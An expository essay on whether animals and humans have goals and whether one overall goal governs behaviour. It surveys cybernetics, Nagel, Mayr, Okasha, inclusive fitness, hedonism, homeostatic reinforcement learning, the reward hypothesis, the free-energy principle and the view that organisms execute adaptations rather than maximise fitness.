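# Do animals and humans have goals? The evidence, and what it implies for modelling artificial agents

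## What it means for a creature to have a goal

In ordinary speech, a goal is an outcome that somebody wants and acts to bring about. People use goals to explain most human behaviour and much animal behaviour. For example, a student revises to pass, and a dog scratches at the door to get out. Some theories hold that everything a creature does serves one ultimate goal, such as survival, reproduction, pleasure or what economists call utility. Biologists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have long argued over both claims, often misunderstanding one another because they do not all mean the same thing by "goal".

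When people say that a swallow flying south in autumn has the goal of reaching a warm place, they may mean that its flight reliably ends in a warm place, even when the wind pushes it off course. They may mean that the swallow has some inner picture of the warm place and wants to be there. Or they may mean that swallows that flew south left more offspring than swallows that stayed, so the function of the flight is to escape the winter. If the swallow were only responding to shortening days, the first and third claims could be true and the second false.

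In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) traces the three readings to three separate debates. Mid-twentieth-century biologists and philosophers asked what makes any process goal-directed, such as the growth of an embryo or the flight of a missile. Researchers in animal cognition ask whether non-human animals act on inner representations of what they want. Evolutionary biologists often treat what a behaviour evolved to do as if it were the organism's own aim.

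### Endpoints reached in spite of disturbance

Scientists have often distrusted talk of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists the usual complaints: such talk seems to assume a special life force, attribute minds to things that lack them, and let future events cause present ones. For example, saying that a swallow leaves in September to reach warm weather in Africa in November seems to make the November weather a cause of the September departure, which is impossible.

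During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that defined purpose without appealing to minds or to causes that come after their effects. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo has such a goal, but a clock does not, because its movement heads for no particular final state, even though a clockmaker built it for a purpose.

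The torpedo steers by negative feedback. It registers the gap between its present state and the final one, and the size of the gap controls the next movement so as to reduce the gap. The same scheme covers an amoeba, which simply follows a moving source, and a cat, which runs towards where the mouse will be. A machine that overcorrects will swing wider and wider around its target. Patients with disease of the cerebellum do much the same when lifting a glass of water to their mouths, so Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

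But feedback requires a signal from something that exists. Suppose a salmon is heading for the stream where it hatched, and the stream has dried up. We would naturally say the fish is still trying to get home, yet it can get no signal from the stream. Okasha uses this case against definitions that rely on feedback alone. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, calls the general difficulty the problem of goal-failure: most definitions in this family implicitly assume success, so they have trouble with a thing that never reaches its goal.

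The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed two signs of a goal, both found in how a whole system behaves. The first is plasticity, which means the system can reach the same state by different routes and from different starting points. The second is persistence, which means it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from that state. The stock example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood.

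Now put a marble in a bowl. It gets to the bottom from any point on the rim, and if a finger pushes it up the side it rolls back. It is as plastic and persistent as anyone could ask, and nobody thinks that it has a goal. (The 1943 definition copes better here, because a marble supplies none of its own energy and so counts as passive.) Nagel saw the problem and added that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, works through six conditions meant to keep the marble and its relatives out, and finds fault with every one:

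- If the condition is two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, since gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing.
- If it is two independent forces that restore the system to its resting state, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes.
- Nagel's own late version required the system's structure, and not the laws of nature alone, to keep disturbance and correction in balance, as the governor on a steam engine does. But a bowl has a structure too. Break it, and the marble no longer comes back.

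Bedau concludes that making a pendulum more complex will never turn it into a goal-seeker. On his account, the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anyone, whereas a woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs. He may be right, but appealing to benefit gives up much of the approach's attraction, which was the prospect of a purely physical description that doesn't mention value.

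The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr instead put the goal inside the organism. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr, 1992) distinguishes a goal from a mere endpoint. A rainstorm has an endpoint, but nothing in the storm set it beforehand. A fertilised egg develops towards the adult because it carries an evolved program, coded information that exists before development begins and guides it. Some of these programs are rigid, and others leave some information to be acquired through experience. *Cause and Effect in Biology* (Mayr, 1961) gives an example of each. A young cowbird raised by foster parents of another species will seek out other cowbirds, though it has never seen one, while a newly hatched goose treats the first moving thing it can follow as its parent.

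The program account handles both awkward cases, because a marble has no program and a salmon keeps its program whether or not there is water in the stream. It also avoids backward causation, since the program comes before the outcome. Nagel replied that the knee jerk is programmed too but has no goal. He also complained that nobody can observe the program. Okasha reasonably dismisses this complaint on the ground that how people recognise a thing is a different question from what makes it that thing. Okasha's own doubt comes from genetics. Which genes are active in a cell depends heavily on the cell's surroundings, so the genome does not look much like a fixed set of instructions that starts a process and directs it to completion.

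Okasha would keep Mayr's idea that goal-directedness depends on something inside the organism, but drop the requirement that it be a program. On Okasha's proposal, a process is goal-directed when an inner state represents the end state and helps to produce the process. The representation need not be conscious. Garson suspects that this is what Mayr meant by "coded information", and notes that the proposal needs an account of how a representation can be mistaken. Many philosophers say that a mistaken representation has failed to perform its function. If function in turn means contribution to a goal, the definitions are circular.

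In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) instead hold that goal-directedness arises from what they call fields, which lie outside the goal-directed thing. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts house plants and thermostats as goal-directed and thinks the water cycle might well be too. Eighty years after the torpedo example, philosophers still have not settled whether the water cycle is goal-directed. Okasha takes seriously the idea that people project goals onto nature, partly because the things classed as goal-directed are so varied.

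### Outcomes that the animal wants

The second sense is narrower and closest to ordinary speech. A represented goal is an outcome that a creature represents internally, values, and therefore acts to bring about. An insect flying towards a lamp may have a goal in the endpoint sense but not in this one. A person can also have a represented goal without having a goal in the endpoint sense. People sometimes take up a goal, then drop it an hour later and do something else. Their behaviour is neither plastic nor persistent, but, as Okasha observes, nobody doubts that they had the goal while it lasted.

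Researchers disagree about how many animals have represented goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language cannot have beliefs or desires. At the other extreme, the botanist Anthony Trewavas insists that plants are literally intelligent. Most researchers hold views somewhere between these two. Carolyn Ristau studied piping plovers, small shorebirds that feign a broken wing when a predator comes near their young. The bird closely adjusts its act to the intruder's position and movements, and Ristau concluded that the plover wants to lead the intruder away.

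But behaviour that looks planned can come from a simple rule. *Portia*, a hunting spider, seems to survey the ground before taking a detour during which it loses sight of its prey. Experiments showed that the spider decides which way to move at each moment using a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view, and the rule happens to lead it to the prey. Cases like this are why researchers are interested in stricter tests, such as those of the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, which check whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome and on the causal link between the action and the outcome.

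### Functions and evolutionary explanations

Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may explain this by saying that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha is blunt that the bee does not really want anything; its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. What the biologist has described is a function, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, whether or not the creature represents that effect. Hearts have the function of pumping blood and not of making a thumping sound, to take a stock example that Garson discusses, because it was the pumping that kept earlier animals with hearts alive and breeding. (Other philosophers define a function by what a part contributes now, whatever its history.)

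Functions belong to traits. When we speak of the bee's "goal", we attribute a purpose to the whole animal and treat all its organs and habits as means to reproductive success, or to inclusive fitness, which also counts the animal's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. This makes sense only where the traits serve roughly the same end, a condition that Okasha calls unity of purpose.

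It also invites a confusion that Mayr tried to clear up with the example of a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire. The bird started south on the night of 25 August, and Mayr gave four causes, which he thought equally legitimate. A warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Its species, unlike that of the screech owl nesting next to it, has evolved a genetic constitution that responds to the cues for migration. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. And a mass of cold air had passed over that day.

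The winter hunger and the inherited constitution make up the ultimate explanation, which covers why a behaviour evolved. The short days and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, make up the proximate explanation, which covers the mechanism in the creature that produces the behaviour now. Both can be correct, so biologists who treat them as rivals have no real disagreement. The list doesn't include anything the warbler wants. If the warbler does have a represented goal, that goal is one of the proximate causes, and "to avoid starving" may be a poor description of it, since the bird leaves in August, well before the hunger that explains its leaving.

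The goal of a behaviour can differ from its function. The philosopher Larry Wright illustrated this with freshwater plankton, which change their depth over the course of the day. Wright said their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. He said the function of the behaviour is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha replies that oxygen is unlikely to be the reason, and that the leading hypothesis is that the daily movement helps the plankton avoid predators. Either way, plankton respond to light, and selection favoured the response because of something that usually goes along with light. In a tank with a movable lamp and no fish, they could go on following the light without gaining anything from it. "Goal" is used here only in the endpoint sense, which doesn't require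 plankton to want anything.

Wright thought that a function could also be a later consequence of the goal. Okasha is less sure, because if a behaviour has one result that leads to another, and the second helps the animal survive, then both results help it survive, and calling only the later one "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The clear cases in which goal and function differ are those like the plankton, where the goal and the advantage merely tend to occur together.

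### Terminal goals, reward and utility

A goal is terminal if a creature wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the creature wants it as a means to something else. Someone may want a bus ticket to get to a hospital, and want to get to the hospital to see a sister, but want to see her for no further reason. A goal can be both, as when a person runs for health and also likes running. These terms describe what a creature wants, which is easily confused with the function its behaviour serves. Eating helps a bird reproduce, but the bird may want food only for its own sake, not as a means to reproducing.

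In animal experiments, a reward is an event, such as the arrival of a food pellet, that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In both settings, reward helps explain how a behaviour came about, but it does not settle what the creature's goal is now. A rat that learned to press a lever for food might keep pressing it out of habit.

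A utility function u assigns numbers to outcomes so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters unless the choices involve gambles. The numbers summarise the person's preferences and do not measure some further thing, such as pleasure, that the person is secretly pursuing. In *Concepts of agency in biology* (2023), Okasha accordingly lists the rational agent of economics and the intentional agent of philosophy as separate concepts. A person with dozens of unrelated terminal goals could still have a utility function if their choices between those goals formed a consistent ranking. So the claim that people maximise utility is much weaker than the claim that there is one thing they all want.

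### Two questions and three positions

The dispute over goals therefore contains two questions. The first is whether creatures have goals at all, in the sense of outcomes that they represent and value. The second is whether a creature with goals also has a single top-level goal and does everything else for the sake of it. Answering the first can leave the second open, because chains of means have to end somewhere but can end in different goals. A rat might pass every test for wanting food and every test for wanting water without showing whether it wants both for the sake of some third thing.

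Some people think a creature has one top-level goal and that all its other goals are means to it, though they disagree about whether that goal is survival, reproduction, pleasure or something else. Pluralists think creatures have many terminal goals, which compete and sometimes conflict, and that serve no higher goal. A third view is that goals are a way of describing behaviour, often a very useful one, and that the description need not correspond to anything inside the creature.

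## The case that one overall goal governs behaviour

An animal that is hungry, cold and frightened has to choose which need to deal with first, even though these needs have nothing obvious in common. Many theorists infer that it compares all its needs on one scale, and that everything it does aims at a good score on that scale. Evolutionary biologists instead infer a single goal from natural selection, which shaped all the animal's organs and habits. All of them should therefore serve whatever natural selection favours.

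The main candidates for the one goal are inclusive fitness, pleasure, bodily balance, reward and the avoidance of surprise. Some of these are compatible, because their supporters make different kinds of claim. Some supporters hold that creatures represent the goal and value it. Others hold that a mechanism inside the creature steers it towards some result, and others hold only that the creature behaves as if it had the goal.

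### Inclusive fitness

Most biologists who study behaviour in the field expect an organism to act as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in the 1960s. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, explain how to calculate it. The calculation starts with the number of offspring that the individual would raise without any social interactions, then adds every gain or loss of offspring that the individual causes, to itself or to others, each multiplied by relatedness, which is 1 for the individual itself and 0 for a random member of the population.

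Suppose a bird would raise four chicks on its own, but gives up one to help a full sister raise three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of ½, so the bird's inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + (½ × 3) = 4.5 rather than 4, and selection should favour helping. (Hamilton's rule gives the general condition.) The sum leaves out the effects of help from other birds because the bird cannot control that help, and an organism can only look designed to increase something it can affect.

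Okasha quotes West and Gardner, who call inclusive fitness the "objective" of an organism's social behaviour, and Grafen, who calls the organism's evolved features an "instrument" for pursuing it. These are as-if descriptions, and nobody in this school thinks that a bird calculates its inclusive fitness. Biologists use them because they work. Levin and Grafen point out that simple reasoning about inclusive fitness can predict how many eggs a species should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, and that researchers can test these predictions without knowing which genes are involved. Grafen has also tried to justify the practice more rigorously. *The formal Darwinism project* sets out to link the mathematics of population change to the mathematics of optimisation.

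Critics have two complaints about inclusive fitness. West and Gardner, in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness*, report the milder one, that it is just one of many mathematical methods for working out which traits selection will favour. The more serious complaint is that inclusive fitness isn't always well defined. Calculating it requires that the effects of individuals' actions add up, but if two hunters together catch more than twice what one could catch alone, their effects don't add up, and it is unclear how much of the surplus each caused. Lehmann and Rousset (2019) therefore ask in their title, *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?* Levin and Grafen accept that no definition works in every model, but defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that researchers studying social behaviour could hardly do without.

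The description also depends on unity of purpose, which some organisms partly lack. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome whose genes destroy the sperm that carry a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm than normal males, but every sperm that survives carries the X, so the genes responsible can spread even though they harm the fly. The fly's mating behaviour still promotes its reproduction while its sperm production works against it, and Okasha argues that a biologist who treated this fly as one agent with one goal would not understand what was happening.

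Okasha adds an imaginary case, of a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, although selection would also favour genes elsewhere in the mouse that suppressed it. Suppression of this kind is common, and it explains why organisms usually do look like single agents. Most of an animal's genes reach the next generation by the same route, so they gain from keeping rebels quiet. Biologists call this majority the "parliament of the genes". (Parasites that take over their host's behaviour can break the unity from outside.)

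So the claim about inclusive fitness could be false, and in a few cases it is. There would be strong evidence against it if biologists found a species whose members, in their natural surroundings, regularly neglected close relatives to help strangers who gave nothing back, and no parasite or selfish genetic element explained the behaviour. Contraception is much weaker evidence. People who use it don't have maximum reproduction as a represented goal, but the biologists never claimed that they did. Human desires evolved when sex usually led to children, and they can work in much the same way now that people can prevent pregnancy.

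### Happiness and pleasure

Aristotle was asking about represented goals. He opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that people want some things for the sake of others. A bridle-maker makes bridles for riders, and cavalry ride for the sake of victory. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the series would never end and desire would be pointless. So if we want one end for itself and everything else for its sake, that end must be the highest good.

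Philosophers have often accused Aristotle of forgetting that different chains of means can end in different goals. His defenders point out that the sentence begins with "if", and that he gives a further argument later. He says that we choose honour, pleasure and understanding partly for themselves but also because we think they will make us happy, whereas nobody chooses happiness for the sake of honour or pleasure. He uses "happiness" to mean living and acting well over a whole life, not a feeling. Some scholars think happiness in this sense contains honour, pleasure and understanding as its parts. If they are right, it may be very hard to distinguish a person with one highest end, as Aristotle describes it, from a person who has arranged several ends sensibly.

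Jeremy Bentham proposed a much more definite goal. In 1789 he wrote that nature had placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", which determine what we do as well as what we ought to do. He thought people could weigh pleasures and pains against each other by their intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. Psychological hedonism is the view that each person's only terminal goal is their own pleasure and freedom from pain.

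Two centuries later, the physiologist Michel Cabanac tried to measure this weighing. Cabanac (1991), in *Pleasure*, proposes that pleasure is the common currency in which animals and people compare different needs. In one experiment, volunteers in swimsuits walked on a treadmill at 3 kilometres an hour while he varied the slope from level to 24 per cent and the room temperature from 25°C down to 5°C. They rated separately how pleasant or unpleasant they found the temperature and the exercise, and Cabanac added the two ratings to map total pleasure. In other sessions he fixed either the slope or the temperature and let the walkers adjust the other. They chose a cold room on a steep slope and a lukewarm one on the level. By the end of an hour they had settled on combinations where the map showed the highest total pleasure.

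Cabanac found the same pattern with 25 mixtures of sweet and sour, where the mixtures people made themselves matched those their earlier ratings favoured, and with discomfort in the chest and legs during a 300-metre climb. Another experiment tested money against bodily discomfort. In *Money versus pain* (1986), Cabanac paid ten men to sit against a wall without a seat, which began to hurt after about fifteen seconds. The pay ranged from 0.2 to about 7.8 francs for every 20 seconds, and each rate was two and a half times the one below it. The time the men held out rose with the logarithm of the pay, so each increase to the next rate added about the same amount of time.

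Theories of this kind risk being circular, because pleasure can explain any choice if the choice is the only evidence of pleasure. Cabanac avoided this problem by asking for the ratings in separate sessions, which is the main strength of his work. But his subjects, who were on a treadmill in swimsuits, had little at stake apart from their comfort and had just spent several sessions attending to it, so it would be surprising if they had chosen on some other basis.

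Even if pleasure is a common currency, it need not be what everyone wants. Money lets a shopper compare boots with cheese, but the shopper may still want the boots and the cheese. Cabanac's own account of pleasure fits this view. Warmth feels pleasant to someone who is chilled and unpleasant to someone who is overheated, and food loses its appeal as hunger fades. He concludes that pleasure marks a stimulus as useful to the body at that moment. A creature could use such a signal to rank its needs without making pleasure its goal.

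Joseph Butler had already objected to the goal version in sermons published in 1726. He argued that pleasure usually comes from getting something we wanted, so we must want things other than pleasure or there would be little to take pleasure in. To use a modern example, a football supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, while someone with no interest in the result is not. The argument works against anyone who says that people want only pleasure. It has less force against hedonists who allow that people want many things, but only as means to pleasure. Some pleasures, such as an unexpected smell of baking, also seem to need no earlier desire.

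If the supporter wanted victory only as a means to delight, she should be just as willing to take a pill that gave her the delight and a false belief that her team had won. Many people say they would refuse such a pill, and the more careful hedonist still has to explain why. The hedonist can reply that they find the thought of being deceived unpleasant now, and that someone who makes a great sacrifice to help a stranger does so because guilt would have been worse. In his experiments on helping, Batson tried to test such replies one at a time. The hedonist's theory is testable only if it specifies in advance which feeling drives a choice, since a suitable feeling can be found after any choice.

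### Bodily balance

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a less subjective candidate for the overall goal, the reduction of bodily needs. He argued that animals learn whatever reduces a need. The idea lost favour, partly because it couldn't explain why animals act before any need arises. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived it in mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They start from a circular definition like the one Cabanac tried to avoid, in which animals seek reward and reward is whatever animals seek. They remove the circularity by defining reward through the state of the body, which a physiologist can measure independently.

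Each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, h\*. The animal's drive, D, is the distance of its whole internal state, H, from the set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward, r, from an outcome that changes the internal state by K is the amount by which the outcome reduces that distance:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If m and n are both 2, D is straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water then has a drive of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal that makes up the food deficit reduces the drive to 4, a reward of 1. A drink that makes up the water deficit reduces it to 3, a reward of 2, so the animal should drink first. If the animal were hungry but not thirsty, the same meal would have a reward of 3. If it needed nothing, the meal would have a reward of −3, because it would push the body away from balance.

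Other values of m and n produce other familiar patterns. With n = 4 and m = 2, and hunger as the only need, a unit of food is worth 5 to an animal that is 3 units short, 3 to one that is 2 units short and 1 to one that is 1 unit short. Hungrier animals do work harder for food, as this predicts. Because each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the animal should also prefer a steady supply to a gamble with the same average.

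Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. Suppose that each moment of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the distances at successive moments are D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the total reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

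which rearranges to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can gain more reward only by reducing the later distances. Without discounting, the intermediate distances would cancel and only the first and last would matter. A week of starvation followed by a feast would then be as good as regular meals.

This takes the future into account, which Hull's theory didn't. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, and a distinctive cue came before each injection. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance, which moves the body away from its set point for a while but keeps it closer overall.

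Other findings are harder to reconcile with a single overall goal. Thirsty animals that had learned to peck a key for water switched readily to a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but never took to one that sent the same amount straight into the stomach, even though both supplied the water they needed. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain estimates an outcome's effect from its taste and feel in the mouth, so water that bypasses the mouth produces no reward. They argue that saccharin appeals to animals, despite having no calories, because its sweet taste makes the brain misjudge its effect. These additions to the theory are reasonable because experimenters can test them by varying taste and nourishment separately.

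To account for overeating, however, the model includes a term, T, that makes very tasty food rewarding whatever the state of the body. This effect may well be real, but with T included, reward is no longer simply the reduction of need. Unless the size of T is estimated from something other than the eating itself, the model could fit any amount of eating.

Taken as a mechanism, the model makes testable predictions. An animal should value a portion so large that it overshoots the set point less than a moderate one. If it is offered one helpful outcome and one harmful outcome that cancel each other out, it should take the helpful one first. If an experimenter cuts the food from each lever press from 1 gram to an eighth of a gram, the animal should press in a short burst before settling to a new rate. None of these predictions requires the animal to represent balance as a goal, since it may just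 want water.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, discuss proposals to extend the model to money and social contact. In one, people set themselves financial targets that act as set points. A physiologist can establish the set point for temperature without watching what the animal chooses, but often the only evidence for a financial set point will be the person's choices about money. The extension may therefore bring back the circular reasoning that the original model avoided, in which a goal is inferred from the same choices it is meant to explain. Keeping a body in balance also doesn't require a single scale. Yoshida and colleagues highlight simulations by Dulberg and others in which each need had a separate learner and the learners competed for control. This seemed to work better in complex surroundings.

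### Reward

In machine learning the claim is more general still. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, states that maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

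- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the creature prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- **Continuity.** If it ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, then some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a certain banana.
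- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function over whole histories. With those four alone the hypothesis holds trivially, as Bowling and colleagues put it, because a theorist can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But calculating that reward may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

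Many ordinary goals fail that condition. For example, a walker may want to go out by one road and come home by the other, without caring which comes first. If the reward is *a* for going out by the coast, *b* for going out by the hills, *c* for coming home by the coast and *d* for coming home by the hills, then the two walks she wants score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two she doesn't want score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the walks she wants can't both score higher than the other two, whatever the numbers. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves in general that for some tasks no reward of this kind exists. A reward can express the walker's goal if it can also depend on the road she went out by.

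Somebody who wants to earn as much as possible while keeping average harm below a fixed limit can violate the earlier conditions of independence and continuity. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, question completeness, because a person may have no answer to how much justice is worth a given amount of happiness, or how a walk on the beach compares with breakfast. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equally good. Abel and colleagues would keep reward but recommend using other ways of describing goals as well.

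The hypothesis concerns whether a reward could represent a creature's preferences, taken as given. It leaves open whether anything in the creature carries such a signal, though neuroscientists have looked for value signals in the brain. A genuine goal that breaks one of the conditions would count against the hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues argue that inconsistent choices alone are not enough, because a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. That is fair, but it rules out most of the behavioural evidence that might have counted against the hypothesis in humans.

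The claim that behaviour maximises a reward is empty unless there are limits on what the reward may depend on. If a creature gets 1 point for doing whatever it in fact does next and 0 for anything else, it maximises reward perfectly, and so does a falling stone scored the same way. Nobody can use this reward to predict anything, because writing it down requires already knowing the behaviour.

### Surprise and survival

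The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle comes close to the same difficulty. It starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of states. A fish spends its life in water, and a human body stays near 37°C. The surprise of a state is −ln p, where p is the probability of finding that kind of creature in that state, so staying alive means keeping surprise low. A creature can't calculate surprise directly. On Friston's account, it instead minimises free energy, an upper limit on surprise that it can work out from its sensations and its internal model of the world. It does this by correcting the model or by acting to make the world fit it. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to their own theory by showing that drive and surprise amount to the same thing if each extra unit of distance from the set points makes a bodily state about 2.7 times less probable.

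The best-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on what the creature expects. Humans expect to eat, move about and meet other people, so starving in the dark would be a very surprising state for them. That answers the objection, but it uses expectations to explain what desires explained before, and a theorist can attribute whatever expectations fit the behaviour, for example that moths expect light and cockroaches expect the dark. Friston accepts that nobody could falsify the principle itself, and says that experiments test the particular models built with it. Those models may describe real mechanisms, but the principle itself is more like a language for writing them.

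In *There is only one goal or drive*, Freestone argues that self-perpetuation is the only thing in nature that deserves to be called a goal, since anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear. Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid and glows only when enough of its own kind are around it. Freestone also mentions predators that eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, and parasites so deadly that they wipe out their hosts and themselves. On this view, both the bacterium's survival and the parasites' extinction support the claim. The argument is tautological, as Freestone admits, and it doesn't help predict when the bacterium will glow.

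## The case that there are many goals and none on top

A woman who skips lunch to finish a report and then leaves work early to see a friend seems to have wanted two different things in one day. Pluralists think she did. In their view, circumstances activate different goals at different times, and some goals fade while others form.

Evolution gives biologists a reason to think in terms of one goal, but it also supplies one of the main arguments for many.

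### Old desires in new surroundings

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that it is a mistake to conclude that organisms strive for fitness because selection favours it. As an example of this thinking, it quotes the primatologist Robin Dunbar, who proposed in 1988 that the varied social behaviour within a species comes from applying a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", in different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides think people make this mistake because they confuse natural selection with the workings of the mind. Natural selection looks a little like goal-seeking, because designs that reproduce better become more common. Some mechanisms in the mind do seek goals, in that they adjust behaviour until the world matches an inner representation. But a gene is common today because of what it did for earlier carriers. An animal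 alive now inherits the mechanism that the gene helps to build, and runs it whether or not it still helps the animal reproduce.

One of their examples comes from the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults, they lacked sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to a mechanism against incest that Edward Westermarck had proposed. Among hunter-gatherers, children who grew up together were often close kin, so selection could favour a mechanism that treats time spent together in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens desire later. Kibbutz children spent those years together even though they weren't kin. Ruling out a whole group of suitable partners had no obvious benefit for anyone's fitness, and nobody there needed to have the goal of avoiding inbreeding.

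A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness in present conditions would have to look for a hidden advantage in choosing strangers as mates over people known since early childhood. Tooby and Cosmides offer the hypothesis that strangers might make better mates because they are easier to deceive. They mean it as a warning that a researcher who adds enough assumptions can always find some advantage.

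In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) applies the same reasoning to sugar. He separates the cause of a taste bud from its physical make-up and its effects. People have taste buds for sweetness because, over thousands of generations, those who liked sugar got more calories and left more children. Physically, the taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make its owner want more of what they just ate. Its effect, in a country with cheap chocolate, may be to make its owner fat and less successful at finding a partner. Yudkowsky gives no figures for that last step, but his argument depends only on the desire persisting when its effects change. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds did aim at fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce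 delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Appetite does respond to some changes, such as a full stomach, which makes food less attractive, as the homeostatic models assume. Our ancestors were often full after a meal, but they rarely had decades of surplus.

Contraception, an example a reader raised in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, separates desire from reproduction more clearly. As long as sex usually led to children, there was little selection pressure for a separate desire for descendants. If people wanted sex only as a means to reproduce, they would see no point in sex with contraception, and men would compete to donate sperm.

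Using contraception takes planning, although the phrase "executing an adaptation" can suggest a reflex. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself that he could open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Similarly, a couple can have the represented goal of sex without a child this year, and pursue it intelligently.

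One reply is that a couple who have two children and look after them well may end up with more grandchildren than a couple who have eight. That might explain some small families, but it is a poor explanation of people who use contraception all their lives and have no children, unless they do a great deal for their nieces and nephews.

This counts heavily against fitness as a represented goal, though it doesn't refute the as-if claim about inclusive fitness, which Tooby and Cosmides accept as a metaphor in biology. It is much weaker evidence against pleasure as the top goal, because people might want both sugar and sex for the pleasure they bring. Pluralists can reply that feedback about fitness comes too late to guide anyone. Grandchildren arrive decades after the choices that led to them, so selection had to rely on cues available at the time, such as sweetness or a face familiar from infancy,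 and different problems come with different cues. But all these cues could still feed into one scale of pleasure, so the evolutionary argument only partly supports pluralism.

### Many goals in one body

An animal with several goals has only one body, which can go only one way at a time. The state of that body helps determine which goal the animal pursues. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* notes that hunger makes foraging more attractive and play less so. Tooby and Cosmides think emotions play a similar role, having evolved to put the whole organism into a mode suited to a recurring kind of situation. Someone who hears footsteps behind her on a dark road stops thinking about dinner without first weighing its value against that of safety.

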